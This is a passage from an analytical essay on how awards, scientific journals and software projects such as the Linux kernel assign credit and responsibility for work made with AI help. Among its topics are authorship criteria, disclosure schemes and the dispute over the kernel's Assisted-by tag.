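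On the day of the ceremony, Sandfall confirmed that it had used AI art in production. The organisers withdrew both awards and gave them to *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed*. The ban covered any use of AI, so they did not have to consider whether a few posters had made the game better, and the studio had admitted the use, so they did not have to detect it. But the interview had been public for months, so they evidently either missed it or did not compare it with the entry.

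The game still won Game of the Year and four other prizes at the D.I.C.E. Awards in February 2026, as Crecente (2026) reports in *Clair Obscur*.

### One script under each rule

Suppose a screenwriter writes a ten-page outline that covers every scene. A model turns it into a 110-page draft, and the writer spends four months rewriting it until only about a tenth of the model's lines remain.

The Nebula Awards, which also honour scripts, would disqualify this one because the model wrote draft language for it. SFWA's guidance disqualifies such a work even if none of that language survives. Under the rule SFWA first announced, the script could have reached the ballot with a note to voters. A game based on the script would be ineligible for the Indie Game Awards.

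The Grammys have no prize for screenplays, but lyrics written this way would meet the human authorship requirement, since four months of rewriting is far more than de minimis. The answer would be much less clear if the writer had changed only a dozen lines, because the claim to authorship would then depend mainly on the outline.

The script would have been eligible at the 98th Academy Awards. Voters probably would not have known that a model was involved, but if they had, they would have had to decide how much its draft mattered. A voter who thinks structure makes a screenplay might have given the writer nearly full credit, while one who thinks dialogue matters most might have worried about the model's surviving lines.

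The 99th rules give no clear answer, because "human-authored" could mean that a human wrote every line or that a human was the author despite having help. Creative Bloq's *Does the Oscars' AI ban really mean anything?* (2026) reads the rule the second way, as excluding only screenplays that are entirely AI-generated. The script would be eligible on that reading but not on the stricter one. SFWA's members fought over the same ambiguity, and the board removed it by adding "wholly or partially". The Academy's rule has no equivalent phrase. The Academy could ask for the outline and the drafts, but it would still need to decide what they had to show.

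### The case for and against strict rules

The basic argument for a ban is that a prize rewards human achievement. Marathon organisers disqualify a runner who takes a bus for one mile, however well that runner covered the rest. Similarly, a writer who has a model write the first draft has arguably skipped the part that many of the other finalists found hardest.

Defenders of bans also argue that nobody can check how much of a work came from AI, since a voter who reads the finished script cannot tell whether the writer replaced 90 per cent of the model's lines or 20 per cent. But a ban is no easier to police, because the same voter cannot tell whether a model was used at all. A ban is easier to apply once the facts come out, as the Indie Game Awards showed by settling the matter in two days. It also makes dishonesty easier to establish, because an entrant who falsely claims to have used no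 AI has broken a clear rule, while one who claims to have led the creative work may only have overestimated their contribution.

The first argument against bans is that filmmakers and game developers already use a lot of AI. Binns and Thomas (2026), in *Most mainstream films already use AI*, report that for most studio features, AI-assisted software helps to extract production requirements from the script, schedule shoots and model budgets. AI tools also clean up sound and make a first pass at editing, and *Dune: Part Two* used machine learning for its characters' blue eyes. A ban on all of this would exclude much of the industry for work that few people would think of praising. If organisers allow exceptions, as SFWA does for spellcheckers, they have to decide which uses matter, which is some of the difficulty the ban was meant to avoid.

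Bans can also punish minor use heavily. *Clair Obscur* lost two prizes over images that players could see for less than a week. Its developer, Sandfall, had made an incorrect declaration, which is a fair reason to withdraw a prize. But a correct declaration would have kept the game out of the competition.

The more serious objection is that authors can benefit from hiding their use of AI. Under the current Nebula rule, an author who admits to using a model is disqualified automatically, while one who says nothing can win unless somebody finds out. SFWA's first version gave authors less reason to lie, because disclosure might have lost them votes but would not have removed them from the ballot. Experiments on how people judge AI users suggest that even this milder penalty can tempt people to keep quiet.

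The Grammys' approach seems the best of these for a field with many separate crafts, because it checks for a human contribution to what the prize rewards. The required contribution is very small, though, and the Recording Academy depends heavily on what entrants tell it. A small literary prize has a better case for a ban, since its voters may care as much about how someone wrote a story as about the result.

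### Praise and responsibility for harm

All these rules assign praise and have little bearing on who answers for harm. Suppose the screenwriter's film falsely portrays a real doctor as a poisoner in one of the model's surviving lines. The doctor's complaint would be against the people who wrote, produced and released the film, whether or not the Academy had considered the script human-authored.

The Academy's consent requirement comes closest to an exception, because it protects performers from having their likenesses used against their will. But breaking it only makes the role ineligible for a prize, and the requirement does not determine who must compensate the performer.

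It is reasonable to leave out the AI's part when giving praise, as the Recording Academy does, because nobody should collect a prize for work they didn't do. Leaving it out makes much less sense when assigning blame. A songwriter who releases a song with a stolen chorus is still responsible for it, even if a model wrote the chorus.

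## Scientific authorship: credit for those who can answer for the work

Most scientific journals credit people as authors only if they also accept responsibility for the paper. An AI system cannot accept responsibility, so it cannot be an author under this rule, however much of the work it did.

### What journal editors require of an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) wrote one of the most widely used versions of this rule. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these criteria:

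- They made "substantial contributions to the conception or design of the work", or to gathering, analysing or interpreting its data.
- They drafted the work or reviewed it "critically for important intellectual content".
- They gave "final approval of the version to be published".
- They agreed "to be accountable for all aspects of the work", which means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

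People who meet only some of the criteria belong in the acknowledgements. Raising the money, supervising the laboratory or correcting the prose does not make someone an author.

A language model can analyse data and draft text, but it cannot agree to be accountable. ICMJE tells authors not to list chatbots as co-authors because a chatbot "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". The human authors are responsible for whatever the AI contributed. They must describe how they used it in both the cover letter and the paper. In the paper, help with writing goes in the acknowledgements, and help with data or figures goes in the methods. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI in January that covers reviewers and editors as well as authors.

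The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, takes the same position, and most publishers follow it. *Authorship in the AI Age* quotes COPE's reasons. AI tools cannot take responsibility for a paper, and because they are not legal entities, they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences.

A model may be able to answer for a paper but have no duty to do so. A reader who finds a gap in an AI-written proof might get a better explanation from the model than from the person who submitted it. But the model has no job or reputation to lose if the proof is wrong, and its maker may retire the model next year. Journals want someone who will still be available to correct the paper.

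ICMJE's criteria don't guarantee that authors can answer for the work. They ask authors to make sure that questions about it get investigated, which authors can do without being able to answer them. ICMJE also expects authors to know which co-author is responsible for which part, so a biologist can rely on a statistician for the statistics. If a model did the statistics, the biologist has no co-author to ask about them.

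Read strictly, the criteria can also leave a paper with no author when AI does nearly everything. Suppose someone gives a model a well-known open problem, reads the proof it returns, approves the text and agrees to be accountable. This person would not count as having made a substantial contribution, because somebody else posed the problem and the model did the analysis. The gap matters much more in mathematics than in medical research, for which ICMJE wrote its criteria, because medical research still needs someone to recruit the patients.

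Journals do not check much of this. ICMJE lets authors decide who qualifies and tells editors not to arbitrate. In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025) invented an AI academic called Rachel So and published AI-generated papers under that name. Between March and October 2025, Rachel So published more than ten papers, was cited, and was invited to review someone else's work. Whoever sent the invitation evidently assumed from the byline that Rachel So was a real scholar.

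### Papers signed by companies and models

In May 2026 OpenAI released a paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. One of its internal models had found the proof, and the paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author. The blog Computational Complexity then named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that it was wrong to single out the people involved in the last stage.

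*Authorship in the AI Age*, a post on the same blog, accepts Bubeck's reason in this case. It adds that OpenAI should list everyone who worked on the model if it published the paper formally, and name at least one person to handle the legal questions. However, the post treats a publicly released model as a tool, so an outside mathematician who proves something with it would have to disclose its role but would not have to list the company.

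Physicists have a custom similar to making a company's authorship depend on who has access to its model, though such a rule may look arbitrary because the model's part in the proof is the same either way. The people who build a new detector sign the papers that come out of it, but nobody lists the manufacturer of a microscope.

A company can do some things that COPE says a model cannot, such as hold copyright and declare its interests. But a company cannot itself answer questions about a proof, and the employees who understand the proof may leave. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major computer science publisher, requires every author to be an identifiable human and does not allow collective authorship. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, a newsletter post about mathematics and AI, points out that OpenAI would therefore have to name people as authors to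 publish in an ACM journal.

The physicist Andrew Strominger and his collaborators had been stuck on a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. An OpenAI model solved it after 12 hours of processing, according to the Harvard Society of Fellows' *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). The byline of the February 2026 physics paper names only people: four physicists and Kevin Weil, an OpenAI employee. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, in *What does generative AI mean for science?*, describe Weil as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2.

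A person can sign for a company because the company can authorise the signature and is bound by it. A model can do neither, so in practice Weil could answer only for himself and his employer. Readers can at least see from his name that OpenAI had an interest in the result. One of the physicists, Alex Lupsasca, also had a connection to the company. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that he had approached OpenAI after its model reproduced one of his best calculations in under half an hour.

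Anthropic has gone further and lists its model Claude as an author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). A reader's comment under *Authorship in the AI Age* mentions an early example, an alternative disproof of the same Erdős conjecture.

When OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026, it argued that attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced. It said that people who claimed authorship of a proof generated entirely by an AI system would misrepresent both what the system did and what human intellectual work is. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into a form that a computer can check, and they took responsibility for the proofs being correct.

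### The case for human authors only

In early June, Sloman (2026) reported in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that mathematicians had signed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever* puts the number of signatories in the thousands. The signatories hold that AI should augment human creativity in mathematics, not replace it. They also affirm "the humanity of authorship", so they would credit only people for a paper.

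OpenAI sells access to its models, so credit for a model is also good advertising for the company. One of the declaration's drafters was therefore not quite right to tell Silicon Reckoner that OpenAI had taken all the responsibility and none of the credit, which the drafter called clever and "extremely political." As a modest remedy, Guo, who proposes judging mathematical merit by subtracting whatever AI could have done, suggests that a disclosure should normally describe what the tools did and not promote a particular product.

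Silicon Reckoner defends the declaration as a political statement, in Aristotle's sense of politics as a matter of the common good. It does not think the declaration's position follows from any universal concept of an author, and it considers the technology industry's vision of mathematics without mathematicians equally political. This seems right, because a community can decide what its bylines are for and may reasonably care about keeping a place for people in the subject.

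Some mathematicians declined to sign because they believe an AI system that generates a valid proof should, in some circumstances, be its author. One reader of the newsletter wrote that whoever takes credit for a paper's good points should also take the blame for its bad ones, and that blaming software is pointless because it makes no difference to the software. Another replied that ACM's rules already require a human author to take responsibility for the whole paper, so listing an AI as co-author would not reduce anyone's accountability.

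The second reader's proposal would make the byline a more accurate record of where the work came from. But it would add little information, because readers cannot tell from the name "Claude" whether the model found the main idea or tidied the references, whereas a written disclosure can tell them. The proposal would also weaken the useful convention that readers can put a question to anyone on the author list.

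A human byline with a detailed disclosure therefore seems better for most jointly made papers. It works less well when people only checked a proof that a model found. "Verified by" would describe them more accurately than "author", and OpenAI reasonably argues that calling them authors would mislead.

### How many authors disclose their use of AI

This arrangement depends on authors disclosing what AI did, and a growing number do. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, when 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial research contribution. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine.

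Some of the increase must reflect greater use, because the models improved so much during the year, and some may reflect greater openness. The figures cannot separate the two or show how many authors used AI without disclosing it. As part of the September count of AI statements, De Bie wrote politely to some authors to remind them that they were responsible for reporting their methods properly.

In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed disclosures of AI use, and researchers to treat writing them as a serious part of research. The essay begins with his own disclosure. He used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples of computer use in mathematics, search for legal precedents, remind him of words he had forgotten and help with the bibliography, but wrote all of the text himself.

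This statement is far more useful than one saying only that the author used AI, because a sceptical reader knows to check the legal precedents. Kretschmer does not say whether he looked them up himself, though most readers would assume that he did. That assumption is fairly harmless for a legal precedent, but it could matter a lot for the central step of a proof.

### Five separate facts about an AI-assisted result

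In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) propose a form of disclosure that would record such checks. They work in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression, and rate each result on five scales.

| What the scale records | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F: who formulated the problem | People gave the AI a specific problem to solve | People gave a broad aim or first question, and the AI proposed a change that materially altered the research | Given only a field to work in, the AI identified the question and explained why it was new and significant | None |
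| S: how AI helped to find the solution | Direct prompting, with brief follow-up at most | A sustained exchange in which people chose directions and caught errors | An automated process involving, for example, search programs, evaluators or several AI agents | None |
| A: who verified the reasoning | No human expert or proof-checking program has checked all the essential reasoning | The authors or qualified collaborators checked or reconstructed all of it | A qualified expert who had no part in producing the proof checked it | A proof-checking program verified a formal version |
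| N: how computations were certified | The proof does not depend on any | Ordinary numerical evidence, such as simulations or plots | A rigorous certificate, such as exact arithmetic or an exhaustive check of finitely many cases | Someone reproduced the certificate independently, or a formal proof covers it and its link to the theorem |
| T: who wrote the explanation | AI wrote the final text, with direction or a brief review from people | AI wrote much of it and the authors revised it | People wrote it or substantially reorganised it | None |

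The numbers are labels, not scores out of three. A higher F means AI did more, while a higher T means people did more. Tian and Narayanan add an asterisk where they inferred a level from context, and a dash where the public account does not support any level.

One of their cases concerns the deletion channel, a model of a communication line that loses some of the bits sent through it without leaving gaps to show where they were. Engineers want to know its capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry messages reliably. In September 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos published bounds that determine the capacity to within a hundredth of a bit.

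Papailiopoulos posed the question himself, so the result is F-0. Teams of AI agents then developed the arguments, ran numerical checks, reviewed the proofs and exchanged results, so it is S-2. He published code that checks the computations rigorously (N-2), and the agents drafted and revised the manuscript under his direction (T-0). Tian and Narayanan rate verification A-0 with an asterisk because Papailiopoulos wrote that he did not fully understand the proof.

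The rigorous computations do not make up for the missing check. The proof reduces the question about capacity to a finite list of numerical claims, which the code then confirms. If the reduction contains a mistake, the code has confirmed the wrong claims. Tian and Narayanan judge a result by its weakest essential step, so they call this one provisional.

The agents audited one another, which is verification in the ordinary sense. Tian and Narayanan leave these audits out of the A scale, which counts only checks by qualified people and proof-checking programs. This is cautious but probably sensible, since similar models may overlook the same mistake.

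### Checking, origin and responsibility

The scales measure origin and verification separately. If AI supplies a key lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one) and the authors check it thoroughly, the reasoning can reach A-1, but the lemma is still the AI's. A proof that people wrote themselves does not reach A-1 if it relies on an AI-generated lemma that nobody has checked.

Tian and Narayanan also do not treat a statement of responsibility as evidence of checking, because an author can sign for a model's proof without working through it. The scheme therefore gives A-1 only when there is evidence that someone checked the complete reasoning.

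Their own table illustrates how often that evidence is missing. Of its 24 entries, seven have a formal proof, six have a clear A-1, one falls between A-1 and A-2, and the deletion-channel result has A-0. The remaining nine have only a dash. In three of these, the authors accepted responsibility for the paper but did not state that anyone had checked all the reasoning. They may well have checked it, but a reader of those papers cannot tell whether they did. The sample is illustrative, so the proportions need not hold elsewhere.

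One sentence would have fixed this. Vincent Tan, who used AI in two papers on a channel shared by two senders, states in each that he independently verified every mathematical statement and proof in the final version. Tian and Narayanan call this statement unusually explicit.

The scheme still relies on what authors choose to report, and it can favour those who report less. Papailiopoulos received the lowest verification level because he admitted that he did not fully understand his proof. If he had accepted responsibility without admitting this, he would probably have received a dash. Copyright applicants face a similar temptation, since those who disclose AI material get narrower certificates. Editors could remove this advantage by treating a dash as A-0 until the authors explain what they checked.

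Reluctance to disclose may also affect the F scale. All 24 entries are F-0, meaning that people chose or formulated the question in every case. Tian and Narayanan treat this as a fact about their sample, not a limit on AI, and they wonder whether an author would willingly admit that a model came up with the question.

An assessment can cover only part of a paper. Hessam Mahdavifar and Ahmad Beirami proved a conjecture about how much a single bit can reveal about a noisy message, then extended the work to several bits. AI produced the single-bit proof under their general direction, but they steered the extension much more closely. Tian and Narayanan rate the two parts separately. They recommend describing the paper as a whole when people and a model have worked together too closely for the parts to be separated.

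They do not use the levels to allocate credit, and they consider percentage splits between people and AI unnecessary and hard to measure. But they expect credit to shift. As AI makes discovery easier, being first to prove something may bring less recognition, while formulating problems, verifying proofs and explaining them may bring more.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the organisers of the "Mathathon", a student competition at the California Institute of Technology, planned to have teams use AI to work on open problems, with AI companies as sponsors. Several thousand people signed a letter of protest, partly because they worried that the companies would take credit for the students' work. The organisers parted ways with the companies and asked the teams to look for new proofs of old results, including some whose existing proofs are very long and hard to follow.

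### What a formally checked proof settles

Level A-3 requires a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The best known is Lean. Its users write the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. Lean checks that each step of the proof follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, so mathematicians can trust an argument that none of them has read.

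They still need to make sure that the formal theorem is the one they care about. A slip in a definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean will accept a proof of the easy one. Someone also has to compare the formal proof with the claims in the paper. OpenAI's public collection includes two related manuscripts about noisy information, and its notes describe a Lean proof for only one of them. A reader who learned only that OpenAI had used Lean might easily assume that both have Lean proofs.

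A formal proof may not help anyone understand why a theorem is true. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, by working with Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge released a four-page note and a Lean archive of 17 million lines. Reading the archive at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

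Lean does much of what readers used to rely on authors for, since they don't have to trust Alpöge's care or reputation to believe that the steps are valid. They can still ask him whether the formal statement is the right one, what the main ideas are, and whose earlier work they build on.

Lean can check that a proof is valid, but it cannot show whose earlier work the proof builds on. Even a perfect formal proof would therefore not settle the dispute about credit that followed OpenAI's announcement that an internal system had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids that carries a million-dollar prize. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the dispute is over whether OpenAI's models could have used data from two mathematicians who were working on a similar breakthrough.

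### Asking authors to explain their work

Some institutions have begun to test authors' understanding directly. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading theoretical computer science conference, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

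Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, so a careless submission can damage a reputation even if the committee rejects it. Each submission also needs a video in which one of the authors explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI, so the committee is trying to establish that at least one person can explain a proof, not who or what produced it.

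The rules have not kept submissions down. In November 2026 the conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 at earlier meetings. There might have been more without the rules, but a limit of five papers per person does little if most of the growth comes from people who submit one or two. It is not yet known whether the videos help reviewers spot authors who do not understand their own papers.

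An author can, however, rehearse a script that a model wrote, and viewers cannot interrupt a video to ask questions. Only one author has to appear, so the others may understand very little. Reviewing the videos also takes time. At ten minutes each, it would take nearly 280 hours, not counting the time needed to check proofs. Still, preparing even a rehearsed explanation forces an author to go through the argument once, which some would not otherwise do.

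Live questions are a better test, and hiring committees have time to ask them because they have only a few finalists. Lance Fortnow, in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), reports that a group of theory faculty want committees to consider all of a candidate's works from before July 2026 but no more than three from then on, and to test how well the candidate understands them. With only three recent papers to read, a committee can question the candidate closely, and the candidate gains nothing by producing more.

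The cut-off date favours older candidates. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2020 can present years of papers from before AI could do much research, while someone who started one in 2025 may have almost none. The younger candidate will depend far more on the interview.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that mathematicians should move away from an "ownership culture", in which careers depend on who proved what first, and give more weight to understanding, judgment and communication. They propose that departments hire and train people on the basis of interviews, talks, discussions, oral examinations and collaborative work, and stop treating papers alone as decisive.

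Such a system could disadvantage excellent mathematicians who are slow or nervous speakers, and favor confident candidates who make a shallow understanding sound deep. An interview is also poor evidence of who discovered a proof, because a candidate who has spent a month studying a model's proof may explain it as well as a person who found it themselves. A department that mainly wants original ideas would have reason to worry about that, but one that needs people to teach, supervise students and judge other people's proofs might be happy to hire either candidate.

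## Code review: one person signs for everything

Software projects, like journals, worry about people submitting work they don't understand, but many keep a more detailed record of who accepted each change. Every change to the Linux kernel carries the names of the people who submitted it and passed it on. The kernel's policy on AI makes the person who submits a change responsible for all of it, however much a model wrote.

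### How a change gets into the kernel

A developer who wants to change the Linux kernel writes a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove, and a message explaining the reason. The developer emails them to a public mailing list and to the maintainers who look after that part of the kernel. Other developers review the patch on the list, and the developer may have to send several corrected versions. A maintainer who accepts the patch records it as a commit, a permanent entry in the project's history, and passes it up to more senior maintainers. The last of them is Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and decides what goes into each release.

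A patch to the Linux kernel can pass through several people, so the project asks each of them for a sign-off, a line that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives their name and email address. Gerrit's *Signed-off-by* reproduces the kernel instructions, which give the purpose as "to improve tracking of who did what". The project introduced the line in 2004, while the company SCO was claiming in court that it owned code in Linux.

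Developers who sign off on a change certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), which states that they wrote the change or otherwise have the right to pass it on under an open-source licence. They also accept that the project will keep a public record of the contribution indefinitely.

The certificate covers a patch's origin and rights, not its quality, so a developer could truthfully sign off on a patch that crashes the computer it runs on. Reviewers record verification in a separate line, "Reviewed-by", after examining the patch and finding no serious problems left.

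The certificate is a poor fit for AI-written code, because a developer who asks a model for a function may have no way of knowing whether the function reproduces someone else's work. LWN, a news site that covers the kernel, reported in 2025 that this worried many developers. If someone later claimed the copyright in such code, the project could face another dispute like SCO's.

### The kernel's rules for AI assistants

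It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reported in April that the kernel's policy on AI came out with Linux 7.0. The original version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding a sign-off, because only humans can legally certify the DCO. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution". Signing off on an AI-assisted patch therefore commits the submitter to much more than the DCO does.

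The original policy also asked for an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool, the version of the model and any specialised analysis programs. An invented commit message in that format might look like this:

```
net: example: free the buffer when setup fails

The driver allocates a buffer during setup but does not free it
if a later step fails. Free it before returning the error.

Fixes: 1a2b3c4d5e6f ("net: example: add receive buffer")
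Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus sparse
Signed-off-by: Ana Author <ana@example.org>
Reviewed-by: Ravi Reviewer <ravi@example.org>
Signed-off-by: Mira Maintainer <mira@example.org>
```

Ana submitted the patch after using Claude and Sparse, a program that looks for errors in code. Ravi reviewed it, and Mira, the maintainer, accepted it. The message doesn't show whether Claude wrote the whole fix or one line of it. It also doesn't show whether Ana read Claude's code before signing, so Mira has to trust that Ana followed the policy.

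### The dispute over the Assisted-by tag

On 1 July 2026, Christian Brauner, a maintainer, started an argument among developers on the mailing list about what the tag was for. In a message that David Hildenbrand quoted in reply, Brauner complained that the kernel's history had begun to work like free advertising for AI companies. He proposed replacing the names of tools and models with "LLM", so that reviewers would still know to take care.

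Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming models. If a copyright ruling went against a particular model, developers could find the commits it might have tainted. They could also trace a model's code if the model proved to introduce a certain kind of security flaw more often. Corbet would not guess whether either use would ever matter. In a message that Mauro Carvalho Chehab quoted, Theodore Ts'o pointed out that some developers use unreleased models whose names may not be public.

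Other developers cared more about what the model had done than which model it was. They suggested adding notes to the tag, ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Konstantin Ryabitsev had been trying a more serious version, "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", and found it easy to teach an AI agent to fill it in. That would give reviewers much better information, but the developer would be relying on the agent to describe its own share of the work.

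Jeff Layton wanted to remove the requirement altogether because not everyone followed it and he thought it was unclear why the project was collecting the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected. He didn't care about statistics or which model a developer had used, but he wanted to know that a model was involved so that he could decide how to review the patch. Laurent Pinchart used the information for that too, and to decide which patches to look at first, but he needed it only when a patch arrived, not in the permanent history.

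Boris Burkov then asked how much AI help a developer could have before a patch needed the tag. He listed seven levels, from a model writing the whole patch in one go to a developer learning something from the AI summary above Google results. He used the tag only when a model had written the patch, including when he had carefully reviewed every line. He left it off when a model had helped him explore designs, diagnose a bug or review his own code, because otherwise almost every patch would need it.

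On Burkov's reading, a patch gets the same tag whether its author has studied it line by line or never read it. The tag records origin, but Kroah-Hartman wanted it as a guide to how much checking a patch needs. Knowing what the author had already checked would be at least as useful for that purpose.

On 22 July Corbet circulated Brauner's patch with his own sign-off added, but he hesitated to apply it without wider agreement.

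### What the current rules require

The project eventually dropped the tag after about 30 kernel developers agreed to do so at their annual Maintainers Summit in Prague on 8 October, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). LWN had counted 18,533 changes in the development of Linux 7.3, and 1,884 of them, about 10 per cent, had the tag. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that roughly 90 per cent of contributors were using language models.

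Those two figures count different things, since someone who uses a model for one patch in ten still counts as a contributor who uses models. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that many people were leaving the tag off. Some had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash. Corbet told the summit that the project should either enforce the requirement or drop it. Vlastimil Babka had pointed out in July that enforcement was hardly possible, because a developer can deny using AI and nobody can prove otherwise.

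Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman now supported removing the tag. Pinchart still wanted the project to set clear expectations about AI. Torvalds replied that developers might as well have to give up compilers, which translate code into processor instructions, and write those instructions by hand. He expects people to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

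The comparison works well against a ban on AI, but Pinchart was asking for disclosure. Compilers also differ from models in an important way. Programmers rarely read what a compiler produces, because a good compiler preserves the meaning of the program they wrote. A model's output includes decisions that its user never specified, so somebody has to read it. According to Brown (2027), in *Zack's Kernel News*, Torvalds came close to accepting this in November 2025, when he wrote that AI can make the result "potentially much more subtle", although he doesn't think the problem is new.

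The current Linux kernel documentation no longer mentions the tag. An AI agent still may not sign off, and the submitter must still review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The documentation also includes detailed instructions for AI assistants that look for bugs. An assistant should try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, build and test a fix, and state plainly what it couldn't test. A person must send the result. These instructions are probably more useful to a maintainer than the tag was, because they require evidence that a fix works.

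Slashdot's headline *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) exaggerates the change. Under the separate *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors should still disclose when a tool created a meaningful amount of a contribution. The summit suggested doing so in the cover letter, an introductory email that reviewers see but does not become part of the commit.

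This suits Pinchart, who needs the information while reviewing. It works much less well for the two uses Corbet described, because someone tracing a security flaw years later will start from the commit and may have to search old emails to learn how the code was made.

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on a personal blog, objects to the change partly for that reason and partly because of copyright. The kernel's licence, the GPL, relies on copyright to make anyone who distributes a modified kernel share the source code. Applicants for US copyright registration must disclaim AI-generated material, so the post argues that once nobody can tell which parts of the kernel AI wrote, nobody will be able to claim copyright in it or enforce the licence.

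That conclusion goes too far, since people wrote much of the kernel before language models existed and their copyright is unaffected. The worry is more reasonable for new code, where an owner may have to show which lines a human wrote. The tag would have helped only modestly with that, because it covered a whole patch and did not identify the AI's lines.

### How other projects divide disclosure from credit

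Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, requires contributors to disclose AI assistance but forbids them to credit an AI tool in the commit, either as a co-author or in an "assisted-by" line. Pinchart quoted LWN's summary of this policy in the July thread, and the summary also appears in an email by Carlos Maiolino. Kubernetes had already adopted a policy close to the kernel's present one, in which reviewers learn about the AI but the permanent record names only people.

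Brauner replied with the policy of systemd, the software that starts and manages other programs on most Linux systems. The policy treats AI like any traditional tool and forbids crediting it. Contributors must be able to explain their code and why they wrote it the way they did. They should have done "all the thinking, planning and understanding" before using a tool for the routine work. Contributors who can't show that they understand their code lose the maintainers' trust, and the project may exclude them.

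The requirement to explain is the strongest part of this policy because a maintainer can test it by asking the contributor a question. The test is imperfect by email, since the contributor could paste in a model's answer. The requirement to do all the thinking before consulting a model is harder to justify. No reviewer can tell whether a contributor had the plan before or after consulting the model, and a contributor who learned it from the model may understand it perfectly well.

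Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned all AI-generated contributions in 2024. According to It's FOSS, Gentoo's council cited copyright risk, code quality and ethical concerns. NetBSD, another operating system, treats AI-generated code as "tainted" and accepts it only with written approval from its core developers.

A ban gives maintainers a simple reason to reject a patch whose author admits to using AI, but like the Nebula Awards' ban, it leaves an author who says nothing better off than one who is honest. Bans may also be getting harder to keep. In November 2026 Libreboot, a project that makes free software for starting up computers, replaced its total ban with a policy of reducing AI-generated code while allowing exceptions when necessary, according to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026).

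### What it means for AI to write 75 per cent of the code

Leading AI developers report that 75 per cent or more of their code is AI code, far higher than the kernel's 10 per cent. Such a figure means little unless the reader knows what the company counted.

Suppose a developer accepts a suggestion of 100 lines, deletes 70 of them and types 50 new ones. If the company counts every line that went into the file, AI wrote 100 of 150, or 67 per cent. If it counts only the lines that remain, AI wrote 30 of 80, or 38 per cent. If it counts commits in which AI played any part, the figure is 100 per cent. Counting characters would give another answer, because some lines are longer than others.

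The kernel had a similar problem. In September, Torvalds joked that everyone would blame AI for the unusual size of a test version of Linux 7.3. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, counted 615 commits from 292 contributors and pointed out that the Assisted-by tag could settle the question, though nobody had published how many commits carried it. Many people seem to have left the tag off, so that count would have given only a minimum for AI-assisted commits.

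Even a perfect count would show only who or what wrote the code. All three percentages in the example stay the same whether the developer studied the 30 surviving lines for an hour or never looked at them. A company where AI writes 90 per cent of the code and engineers check it thoroughly may well be safer than one where AI writes 30 per cent and nobody checks it.

The share is indirectly connected to checking, because AI lets people produce more code. If a team produces three times as much code but spends the same hours reviewing it, each line gets a third of the attention. The kernel's 18,533 changes were a record for a development cycle, which normally lasts nine or ten weeks, so maintainers were accepting roughly 2,000 a week. They now have some help from AI tools that review patches. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that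 Jakub Kicinski announced in August that there was a budget for using Meta's language models for this.

### Whether responsibility makes people check

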